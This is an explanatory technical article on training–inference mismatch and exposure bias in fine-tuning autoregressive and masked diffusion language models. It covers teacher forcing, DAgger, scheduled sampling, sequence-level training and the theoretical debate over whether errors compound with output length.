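# Training–inference mismatch in fine-tuning generative models

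## What the model sees in fine-tuning and what it sees in use

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles in small pieces called tokens (words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks). It writes by choosing tokens with high probability. Developers first train the model on a very large general corpus, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples suited to its intended use. In the most common method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with a good response, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that response.

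In fine-tuning, the model learns from finished responses that a person or another model has already got right. In use, it has only the prompt and whatever it has written so far, including any mistakes. Differences of this kind are called training–inference mismatch, where "inference" means running a trained model.

The mismatch takes different forms in autoregressive and diffusion language models. Autoregressive models, which include most large language models, write one token at a time from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once. They were small research prototypes until recently, but *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) lists open models from Google and NVIDIA with tens of billions of parameters.

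A short arithmetic problem shows the differences. Suppose the prompt asks for 3×4−2, and the reference response in the training set is "3×4=12, 12−2=10, answer 10". If every number, sign, comma and word counts as one token, the response has 14 tokens.

### Autoregressive models and teacher forcing

An autoregressive model splits the probability of a whole response into a product of next-token probabilities. For a prompt $c$ and a response $x$ of $L$ tokens,

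$$p_\theta(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The response tokens that come before $x_i$ are its prefix. Everything the model can see when it predicts $x_i$, prompt included, is its context. The split itself involves no approximation, since any distribution over sequences factorises like this. Error enters only because the network estimates each factor imperfectly.

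SFT adjusts the parameters to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,x)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training examples. At each position the model pays minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the reference token. If it gives "12" a probability of 0.9 after "3×4=", it pays about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, it pays about 2.3.

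The prefix in every term of that sum comes from the reference response. This is teacher forcing: training each prediction on the correct preceding tokens instead of the model's own. Suppose that the half-trained model prefers 14 after "3×4=". The loss penalises the preference, and then the next term carries on from "3×4=12," as though the model had got it right. By the time it has to predict the result of the subtraction, its context is the prompt followed by

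> 3×4=12, 12−2=

The arrangement is simple and takes little compute. All the prefixes exist before training starts, so the network can make its 14 predictions in a single parallel pass.

In use, the model picks a token, adds it to the prefix and predicts the next one from the result. If it picks 14, it must go on from

> 3×4=14,

and a set of correct responses contains no such line. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, state the difference in terms of where the prefixes come from. Training measures the model's error on prefixes from the data, while use incurs its error on prefixes from the model:

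$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{<i}\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\text{error at } i\big] \quad\text{against}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x_{<i}\sim p_\theta}\big[\text{error at } i\big].$$

The two are equal if the model reproduces the data distribution exactly, which no real model does. Arora and colleagues also describe how the gap could widen. A wrong token makes the context unfamiliar, which makes another wrong token more likely, and the text drifts further from the training set.

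Exposure bias is the harm that results when a model trained on correct contexts has to continue from its own output. The term goes back to *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015). Many authors, including Arora and colleagues, use it for the mismatch between training and inference contexts, whether or not that mismatch causes harm. Any imperfect model trained by teacher forcing has the mismatch, but whether it causes noticeable harm is a disputed empirical question.

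### Masked diffusion

A diffusion language model learns to repair damaged text. In a masked diffusion language model, the type that most open-source diffusion language models build on, tokens are replaced with a mask symbol (□ here). Each training step draws a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and masks each token independently with probability $t$. The model then predicts the masked tokens from the visible tokens on either side.

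Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA from scratch in this way. For SFT they left the prompt intact and masked only the response, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,c,x,\tilde{x}}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{x}_i = \square]\,\log p_\theta(x_i \mid c, \tilde{x})\right],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the response with its masks. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ restricts the loss to hidden positions. The factor $1/t$ makes up for the fact that a low masking rate leaves few positions to score. The random rate matters because the model will have to write from nothing: it starts with every position hidden and ends with none, so it needs practice at every rate in between. Older gap-filling models such as BERT trained at one fixed rate. The random rate also gives the loss a meaning as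 a generative objective, since it is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text.

One draw of the masks for the sum might be

> 3×4=□, □−□=□, answer 10

Here the 12 needed for the subtraction is missing and the final answer is visible, neither of which could happen under teacher forcing. The model can therefore copy the result of the subtraction from the end of the line.

Neither is rare. At the position that holds the subtraction's result, exactly half of the loss weight, averaged over all masking rates with the $1/t$ factor, falls on contexts in which the final 10 is visible ($\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = 1/2$). The context an autoregressive model would have there, with all ten earlier tokens visible and all three later ones hidden, receives one part in 4,004 ($\int_0^1 t^3(1-t)^{10}\,dt$).

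Fine-tuning methods differ in whether they mask the prompt. In SFT for iLLaDA, LLaDA's successor, Nie, Min and colleagues (*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2026) applied masks to the whole training sequence, so parts of the question could be masked too.

The model starts with every token of the response masked. It predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident in, masks the rest again and repeats. It can fill in tokens in any order, so it may settle the final answer before the working. In that case it sees future tokens, as it does in fine-tuning, but here they are its own guesses.

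In basic masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in, as *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out. Kuleshov and colleagues trace this to the training process, which only adds masks and so gives the model no examples of revising a visible token. Many newer systems add a revision step.

Diffusion models have a version of the autoregressive model's problem. *MemDLM* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model learns to fill in missing tokens in a single step, from visible tokens that are all correct, but in use generates text over many steps, each starting from its own earlier predictions.

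### Writing block by block

Masking a whole response at once requires fixing its length beforehand. Most large diffusion models therefore use blockwise decoding, which writes the response from left to right in fixed-size blocks and fills each block in parallel. A completed block no longer changes, so the system can store the computations on it and reuse them. Kuleshov and colleagues give block sizes of 16 tokens for Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for LLaDA and 256 for Gemma Diffusion.

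With blocks of six tokens the sum divides into "3×4=12,", "12−2=10," and "answer 10" with some padding. Halfway through the second block the model might see

> 3×4=12, 12−□=□□

The third block contributes nothing at this point. In LLaDA2.1, a later model in the same family, the attention pattern enforces this by letting each position attend only to its own block and earlier ones. *Adaptive Block Diffusion* (Jain, 2026) describes every such state by two numbers, the length of the prefix and the length of the window that the model is filling.

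SFT with random masks over the whole response does not specifically train the model on these states. In *Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out that it masks some tokens in the prefix and reveals some later ones, and they derive a bound on how much these two effects can distort the gradient.

Their account does need one correction. They describe the prefix in use as clean and "pristine", and so it is in the sense that no masks remain in it. But the model wrote it. A complete prefix can still contain a mistake, and after a slip in the first block the model would start the second from

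> 3×4=14, □□□□□□

with the 14 frozen in place.

### Wrong, missing and visible future tokens

The contexts above differ in three ways. A *wrong token* is an incorrect token that appears in the context with nothing to mark it as incorrect, like the 14. A *missing token* is hidden by a mask, like the 12 in the randomly masked line. A *visible future token* comes later in the response than the token the model is predicting, like the final 10 when the subtraction is still blank. The table shows where each occurs, assuming correct reference responses and, for the diffusion models, SFT with random masks over the whole response.

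| | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion, whole response at once | Masked diffusion, block by block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong token | in use only | in use only | in use only |
| Missing token | never | in training and in use | in training; in use only within the current block |
| Visible future token | never | in training and in use | in training; in use only within the current block |

The first row is the same in every column because any model trained on correct text can have its own errors in its context for the first time in use. The other two rows apply only to diffusion models, and they are serious candidates for a mismatch mainly in the last column, where training supplies gaps and future tokens that the decoder will not. The table leaves out some diffusion models, such as Gemma Diffusion, which corrupts text with random vocabulary tokens instead of masks. Its training contexts therefore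 contain many wrong tokens, but these are random rather than generated by the model.

Missing tokens and wrong tokens may look like two degrees of the same damage, but they act on a prediction differently. A missing token is only a gap. When some tokens are hidden, the ideal prediction is an average over everything they might be:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}}) = \sum_{x_{\text{hidden}}} p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}}, x_{\text{hidden}})\; p(x_{\text{hidden}} \mid x_{\text{visible}}).$$

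Suppose, ignoring the prompt, that the model sees "3×4=□" and gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and 14 a probability of 0.1. If it then subtracts 2 without error, it should give 10 a probability of 0.9 and 12 a probability of 0.1, so the right answer is still well ahead. If the blank is filled with 14, the sum over its possible values has only one term. Nothing in the context marks the 14 as wrong, and a model that treats the line as correct moves all the probability to 12.

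*Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) tested a 16-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2.1 on the sentence "I went to [X] and visited the □ Tower", changing only the word at X. With "France" at X, the model gave "Eiffel" a probability of 0.97. With a mask, the probability was 0.82. With "Japan", the model switched to "Tokyo" at 0.91. The nonsensical "banana" cut "Eiffel" to 0.33 without pushing the model towards any particular alternative. Only "Japan", the plausible error, led to a confident wrong answer. This is a problem because a model's own errors tend to be plausible.

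This example uses one hand-made sentence and one model, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters. "Tokyo" is wrong only because the trip was supposed to be to France. Yao concluded there that replacing a wrong token with a mask is always safe. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026), also by Yao, drops that claim and says that a mask's effect depends on the context and the model. That seems right, because training places masks at random, whereas a decoder that fills in its confident predictions first leaves masks wherever the model is unsure.

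### When the right answer changes too

What happens after "3×4=14," has two possible interpretations. One is that only the contexts have changed. Each context has one correct distribution over next tokens, the same in training and in use, but the model has not been trained on contexts like this one. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the conditional distribution of outputs stays the same. The other interpretation is that the conditional distribution has changed, which is called concept shift.

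Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, interpret exposure bias in the first sense. They add that because SFT always supplies correct prefixes, it implicitly teaches the model that all the preceding steps are right. A model that had learned this would continue with "14−2=12".

On the second reading, the right continuation has changed as well. The reference response continues with "12−2=10", which no longer follows from the line before it. Continuing with "14−2=12" is consistent but gives the wrong answer. A user would want the model to stop and say that 3×4 is 12, but the reference response contains no such correction. Ranzato and colleagues give an example from ordinary prose, in which the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". A training method that feeds the model its own words but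 keeps the reference targets will now push it to write "walk" a second time.

If the context hides part of a correct response or reveals some of its later tokens, the reference token is still a correct continuation to learn from, because everything visible in the context matches that response. If the context contains a wrong token, the reference token may no longer be a correct continuation, and someone has to decide what the right one is.

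## The case for training on the model's own output

A model fine-tuned only on correct text is not trained to continue after a mistake. The best argument that this matters comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task, such as steering a car, by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Researchers working on text later adopted the argument and its mathematics.

### What one slip can cost

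Suppose a learner makes $T$ decisions in a row, and each decision helps determine the next state it sees (for a driver, the view of the road). Its training data contain only states that the expert reached, and in those it disagrees with the expert a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. When it acts alone, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

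The reasoning is short. Until its first disagreement, the learner is in exactly the states where the expert would have been. So the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, the learner's error rate at that step on the expert's states. From there on its training guarantees nothing, and at worst it pays 1 for the slip and 1 for every later step, $T-t+1$ in all. Summing over the possible times of the first slip gives

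$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon$ the average of the $\epsilon_t$. A longer task offers more chances to slip, and each slip has more steps left to spoil, hence the square.

Suppose a language model gets 1% of tokens wrong when the preceding text is correct, and never recovers from an error. In a 100-token response, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If every token from the first error onwards counts as wrong, the average response has 37 wrong tokens. The same model would average one wrong token if it were given the correct preceding text at every step.

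A model with a 1% error rate would produce the 63% whatever text it trained on, so that figure isn't itself a symptom of exposure bias. In this argument, teacher forcing is responsible only for the other 36 tokens.

The quadratic growth of errors with response length is clearest when errors are rare. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making its first error at each token, and every token after that error is also wrong, a 100-token response has about 0.5 wrong tokens on average and a 1,000-token response has about 48. For much longer responses, growth slows toward linear, because a response can't have more wrong tokens than it has tokens.

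Some tasks really do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12 .$$

The same formula arises in the simple task of writing a row of bits, each equal to the one before. In a row of 100 bits, a learner that sees the correct previous bit and errs 1% of the time makes one mistake on average. If it sees its own previous bit instead, each slip makes the bits after it wrong until another slip flips them back, and it makes about 29 mistakes. So no general guarantee can improve on quadratic growth. But the copying task is extreme because the previous bit is the learner's only information about what to write, whereas a model answering a question still has the question as input.

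### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data where the learner goes:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new learner on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

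At the end, the version that does best on held-out trials is the one to keep.

Suppose that training on its own output gives the learner an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Start with a run in which the expert makes all $T$ decisions, and hand them to the learner one at a time, from first to last. The learner gets each new decision wrong with probability $\epsilon$ on average, and a mistake adds at most $u$ to the cost because the expert still makes the remaining decisions. After all $T$ changes, the expected extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$.

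If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. If the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the loss can again grow in proportion to $T^2$.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, DAgger guarantees that at least one of the learners has an extra cost of no more than $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single learner over all the states collected in $N$ rounds. This error may well be higher than the original $\epsilon$, because that learner has to copy the expert in a much wider range of situations, including some bad ones. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

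The expert's recordings in these experiments had few examples of recovering from mistakes. In a kart-racing game, a controller trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps. The laps were nearly all alike, and few showed how to get back from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner trained on its play would get stuck against obstacles, having seen no examples of how to get out.

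The DAgger experiment closest to text generation was reading handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous letter as a clue. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is modest, but the image of each letter already provides most of the information needed to identify it.

### Scheduled sampling

DAgger needs an expert who can give the correct action in any state. Reference responses can't do that, because each one shows only how to continue its own prefixes. Ranzato and colleagues point out that finding the best next word after an arbitrary generated sequence is generally intractable.

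Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, got round this by keeping the reference token as the target everywhere and changing only the context. At each position in a training response:

1. The model predicts the next token and pays the usual loss on the reference token.
2. It also draws a token from its own prediction.
3. With probability $q$ the reference token goes into the context, and otherwise the drawn token does.
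4. Training moves on to the next position, with whatever the context now contains.

Early in training, the model's own tokens are close to random, so $q$ starts near 1 and falls over time. One schedule is $q_i = k/(k+e^{i/k})$, where $i$ is the training step and $k$ controls how quickly $q$ falls. With $k=1000$, the context is almost all reference text at first and half reference text by about step 6,900.

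In the arithmetic example, a 14 sampled after "3×4=" can now enter the context during training, but the target is still the reference's "12−2=10", which doesn't follow from 14.

Bengio and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. The speech figures are error rates, so lower is better there.

| | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Always the model's own tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions (BLEU-4, overlap with human captions) | 28.8 | 30.6 | 11.2 |
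| Sentence parsing (F1) | 86.5 | 88.1 | often not valid trees |
| Speech (frames mislabelled) | 46.0% | 34.5% | 35.8% |

In the speech experiment, the teacher-forced model mislabelled 15% of frames when it was given the correct previous labels and 46% when it had to use its own. Bengio and colleagues' explanation is that neighbouring frames usually share a label, so the model had learned to rely on the previous label and made too little use of the audio. Scheduled sampling removed this reliance, and the model's error rate was about the same in both conditions (34.3% and 34.5%).

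In captioning, part of the gain did not come from training on the model's own mistakes, since mixing in uniformly random tokens instead of the model's tokens raised the score from 28.8 to 29.2.

Models trained without any correct prefixes did very badly on captioning and parsing. Choosing at random between correct tokens and the model's own once per response, instead of once per token, did about as badly on captioning. These experiments therefore support gradually mixing the model's own output into training, not training on it alone.

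Training on the model's own output can also be slower. Bengio and colleagues saw no slowdown in 2015 because their recurrent networks already read input one token at a time, but current models would have to give up the single parallel pass that teacher forcing allows. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the original procedure is inherently sequential, because each context token depends on the ones drawn before it.

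### Rewarding the whole output

Ranzato and colleagues avoided the need for a correct next token after a wrong prefix by not asking for one. Their model writes a complete output, and a single score $r$ then measures how much of the reference's wording it contains. The training signal comes from REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. At each position, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores for the vocabulary is

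$$(r-\bar r)\,\big(p-\mathbf{1}_{w}\big),$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $\mathbf{1}_w$ has a 1 at the word the model drew and 0 elsewhere, and $\bar r$ is an estimate of the reward the model could expect at that point. Teacher forcing has the gradient $p-\mathbf{1}_{w}$ with the reference word as $w$. In sequence-level training the model's own word takes that place, and the update makes the word more likely if the output scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse.

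Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge when starting from a random model, because with about 10,000 words to choose from at every position, almost no random output earns a useful reward. Their method, MIXER, therefore begins with ordinary teacher forcing. It then switches the last two or three words of each output to REINFORCE and extends this backward by the same number of words at a time until it covers the whole output.

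MIXER beat teacher forcing on summarisation (16.2 against 13.0), translation (20.7 against 17.7) and captioning (29.2 against 27.8). Scheduled sampling scored between the two on translation and captioning, and below teacher forcing on summarisation.

The removal of exposure bias can't be credited with all of this, because MIXER trained the model on its own prefixes and also trained it directly on the test metric. The second change clearly mattered. The summarisation model that did so well had trained on ROUGE, and it scored 5.8 on BLEU, another measure of overlap, while teacher forcing scored 8.2. Ranzato and colleagues conclude that the experiments show the importance of optimising the metric used at test time.

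### Measuring the build-up

None of this work measured whether errors accumulate as the theory allows. Arora and colleagues tried to measure this in 2022, on a model that is now very old.

They began by showing that teacher forcing is the same thing as behaviour cloning, the imitation method that trains only on the expert's recorded decisions and has the $T^2\epsilon$ bound. The context is the state, the next token is the decision, and appending the token produces the next state. The expert is an oracle $o$, the ideal source of the text. They define the loss in a given context as

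$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim o}\left[\log\frac{o(w\mid \text{context})}{p_\theta(w\mid \text{context})}\right].$$

Averaged over contexts from the oracle's text, this differs from the teacher-forcing loss only by a term that doesn't depend on the model, so the same parameters minimise both.

Now let $\epsilon$ be the average loss per token over the first $l$ tokens when the contexts are correct, and let $R$ be the total loss over those $l$ tokens when the model has written the contexts itself. Without any accumulation, $R$ would equal $l\epsilon$. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which it is larger:

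$$\frac{R-l\epsilon}{l\epsilon}\times 100\%.$$

Measuring how errors accumulate requires an oracle. Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, using as the oracle another GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The model continued 20,000 passages from that corpus, each 50 tokens long, to a length of up to 512 tokens. The total error grew faster than the length, "near-quadratically" in their description. The excess over linear growth was 61% when the model always chose the most probable token, 39% when it sampled from its predicted probabilities, and 25% when it sampled from a somewhat flattened version of them. Repetition followed a similar order. On a measure of repeated four-token sequences, always choosing the most probable token scored 0.90 and the flattened sampling 0.16, compared with 0.03 for human text.

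Perplexity, the usual metric for a language model's quality, measures $\epsilon$ but not $R$. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on held-out text, where the prefix is correct at every position. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the per-token error on correct contexts, but only 0.40 with the per-token error on contexts the model had written. GPT-2 had a respectable perplexity of 37.5 on the Wikipedia corpus, but when it always chose the most probable token, it repeated one sentence about a blockade over and over.

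The perplexity point holds for any model, but the measurement is weaker support for the position than it looks. An excess of 61% means that total error was 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation, while the worst case at that length is several hundred times. Errors did accumulate, but the quadratic term was small. The oracle was also closely related to the model it judged and was itself fine-tuned with teacher forcing, so it may be a poor guide to the right next token after a page of rambling GPT-2 text. The study compared ways of choosing tokens, and none of its models trained on its own output.

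### Who makes the argument in 2026

Today the argument is mostly used to justify on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities on text that the student wrote. The teacher can give its probabilities after any prefix, so it serves as the expert that Bengio and colleagues lacked. *On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers fine-tuning tools, names DAgger as an inspiration. It compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, who makes excellent moves in positions that a novice will rarely reach. It also describes the compounding of errors as "particularly acute" on long sequences. In a 2026 post, Fu, Huang and colleagues see a shared shift towards supervising model-written text in public reports from Thinking Machines Lab and the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5.

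Long outputs give the old argument new force. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens of working before it answers, so an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens is enough for the same 63% chance of at least one error. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) says that training a student only on its teacher's reasoning "inevitably" leads to an error cascade. Shen and colleagues call teacher forcing a "comfort zone" in which a model never learns to recover from failure. Other papers treat the matter as settled. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites Arora and colleagues for the statement that distillation on fixed text suffers from exposure bias, and doesn't argue the point further.

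The evidence for "inevitably" is thin. Wang and colleagues compared a student's next-token predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the teacher's reasoning, and found that the two differ more as the text gets longer. This doesn't show that the student is making more mistakes, because two correct solutions to the same problem would also call for increasingly different next tokens as they diverged.

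*Looped Latent Attention* (2026) provides a better case. It compresses the stored computations that a model reuses as it writes. When trained on the original model's text, the compressed model could closely match the original's predictions on that text but still fail on long answers to competition maths problems. Some of those answers never ended. Its accuracy fell far more steeply with answer length than the original's, although sorting answers by length slightly exaggerates this difference because a model that has gone wrong tends to keep writing. After training on its own output, the compressed model's accuracy stayed close to the original's at every length, as expected. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models stored with very few bits per parameter.

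### What has to be true for the argument to work

The worst case requires that a model knows nothing useful about contexts outside its training set. The theorem covers every learner, including one that fails after a single odd token. A language model has read a vast amount of text before fine-tuning, including errors and corrections, and may well recover. If it usually does, its loss already grows roughly in proportion to length and there is little left to fix. Recent theory treats the worst case as an open question rather than a given. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) studies when the error stays bounded over long chains of steps. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) finds four regimes in a mathematical model of reasoning, depending on the context length and the amount of training text. Errors grow quadratically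 in one regime, grow exponentially in another, and stay bounded or vanish in the other two.

On-policy training also depends on two conditions, which Song and Zheng (2026) set out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*: the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, and the learner can keep its own error low in the states that follow them. A human driver easily meets the first condition. A teacher model faced with a student's muddled derivation may not, and this is Wang and colleagues' main objection to on-policy distillation. A small student may fail the second condition. On-policy training also doesn't automatically help with long outputs. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that letting reasoning models teach themselves, with the solution in view, made them worse on long reasoning.

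Finally, the square depends on counting a loss at every token. In prose, many disagreements with the expert are harmless ("large" for "big"). In mathematics, a user mostly cares about the final answer, so a response can lose at most 1 in total, however many tokens follow the slip. The derivation above then gives a teacher-forced model an extra failure rate of at most $T\epsilon$. Training on the model's own output can still improve on that, because its bound is $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is now the most that one wrong token can lower the expert's chance of finishing correctly. If a slip never lowers a strong teacher's chance by more than five percentage points, and the student's error rate is as low on its own text as on the teacher's, the guarantee is twenty times better. If the teacher is no more able than the student to recover from a slip, the guarantee is no better.

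## The case that the standard training objective is not at fault

Teacher forcing saves the compute of generating text during training, but it also follows from maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. Here the data are whole responses. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. The SFT loss is the negative of that sum, so the correct prefixes are part of the likelihood itself. Schmidt (2019) points out in *Generalization in Generation* that anyone who cares only about likelihood has no reason to replace them with generated text. Next-token training therefore fits a distribution over complete responses, the same distribution the model samples from in use.

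### A guarantee with no length in it

How good is the fit? Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider a set $\Pi$ of candidate models that includes $\pi^\star$, the source of the training text. The learner sees $n$ complete sequences from $\pi^\star$ and picks the candidate $\hat\pi$ with the lowest total log-loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star}\big)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

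$P^{\pi}$ is the distribution over whole sequences that model $\pi$ produces when it writes on its own. $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates, and $\delta$ is the chance that the training sample happens to be misleading. $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2,$$

which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no sequence in common. The number of tokens in a sequence appears nowhere in the bound.

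With a million candidates, 10,000 training sequences and $\delta=0.01$, the squared distance is at most 0.0037. If we grade every output from 0 to 1, the learned model's average grade is at most 0.06 below the source's. If the source always gives the same response to a given prompt, the gap is at most about 0.015.

Length drops out in that last case because one wrong token anywhere in a training sequence is enough to rule out a candidate. Suppose a candidate makes a mistake somewhere in 1% of its responses. The chance that 2,000 training sequences never expose it is $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them is not ruled out is about 0.2%, whether the responses have ten tokens or ten thousand. A candidate reads reference text in training and its own text in use, but the two are the same until its first mistake, so the chance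 of making a mistake somewhere in the response is the same in both settings.

This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, which takes the per-token error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues analyze the error rate that remains after training. If 1% of responses contain a mistake, the rate of first mistakes is about one in 10,000 tokens for 100-token responses and one in a million for 10,000-token responses. With that 1% fixed, the total loss grows only in proportion to length, even if a mistake spoils everything after it. Asking an expert about the learner's own states, as DAgger does, can't improve on this in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with only two candidate models in which the expert could recover from any wrong step with little loss, yet every learner, including those that can question the expert, loses an amount proportional to length.

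The guarantee requires that the candidates include the true source and that their variety not grow with length. The second condition is plausible for a transformer because it uses the same parameters at every position. If every position had its own parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with length and DAgger could do better. Most text has many acceptable continuations, and for such a source the quality gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, not $1/n$. If every token can affect quality, the number of training sequences needed can then grow with the square of the length, although learners that query the expert face the same limit.

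Foster and colleagues also describe a case in which being able to ask the expert during training helps for a reason unrelated to length. The expert's first step is very hard to imitate, but correcting a bad first step is easy. A learner trained only on recordings has to master the hard step, while one that can ask what to do after its own bad step only has to learn the correction. Although they call the example "somewhat contrived", it's a fair model of a small student that can't match its teacher's insight but could still learn to check its work.

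Foster and colleagues trained one neural network to copy another, the expert, with the same architecture, so an exact copy was always possible. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall barely changed as the task grew from 50 steps to 500. In the one language task, where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert, and the size of the expert's weights did grow with length. This is consistent with the theorem, but it also shows how hard the theorem is to test on language, where longer tasks are usually harder too.

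### Exposure bias as poor generalisation

Schmidt argues that exposure bias is a lack of generalisation, judged by a standard other than likelihood, which researchers usually leave unstated. With enough capacity, a model can match its training distribution exactly under teacher forcing. If it then writes badly after an unusual prefix, it has failed to generalise from its examples to a context they don't contain, which is the ordinary problem of machine learning. On this view, methods that alter the context work as regularisers, which keep a model from fitting its training set too closely. The small gain that Bengio and colleagues got from putting uniformly random words in the context fits this account.

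To some extent this only renames the problem, since those who worry about exposure bias would agree that the model generalises badly to its own text. But the new name widens the choice of remedies, because more varied data or a better pretrained model might work as well as training on the model's own output. Schmidt doesn't fully defend likelihood, either. A test set's likelihood can't distinguish a model that assigns probability to malformed sentences from one that assigns it to good sentences missing from the test set. Schmidt's own method adds a reward based on word embeddings, numerical representations of word meaning.

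### Why scheduled sampling learns the wrong distribution

Suppose the training data consist of "new york" and "los angeles", half each, and a model already reproduces them perfectly. Now train it with scheduled sampling, always putting the model's own first word into the context while keeping the reference's second word as the target. The model draws its first word without regard to the reference, so four cases are equally likely:

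| Reference | Model's first word | Target for the second word |
|---|---|---|
| new york | new | york |
| new york | los | york |
| los angeles | new | angeles |
| los angeles | los | angeles |

When the context word is always sampled from the model, the target after "los" is "york" as often as "angeles". To minimise the loss, the model must give each a probability of one half, so even a model that was perfect before training will then write "los york" or "new angeles" half the time. If the reference word stays in the context with probability $q$, the share of mismatched pairs is $(1-q)/2$, so $q=0.5$ gives 25% and only teacher forcing, with $q=1$, gives none.

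Statisticians call a method consistent if it recovers the true distribution given enough data and a flexible enough model. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) proves that scheduled sampling is inconsistent for sequences of two symbols. As $q$ falls to 0, the best solution becomes $P(x_1)P(x_2)$, which makes the second symbol independent of the first. Huszár suggests that in longer sequences, the method pushes a model to memorise which words are common at each position and ignore the prefix. Such a model would recover easily from its mistakes, because they wouldn't affect its later output, but it would be useless for writing text.

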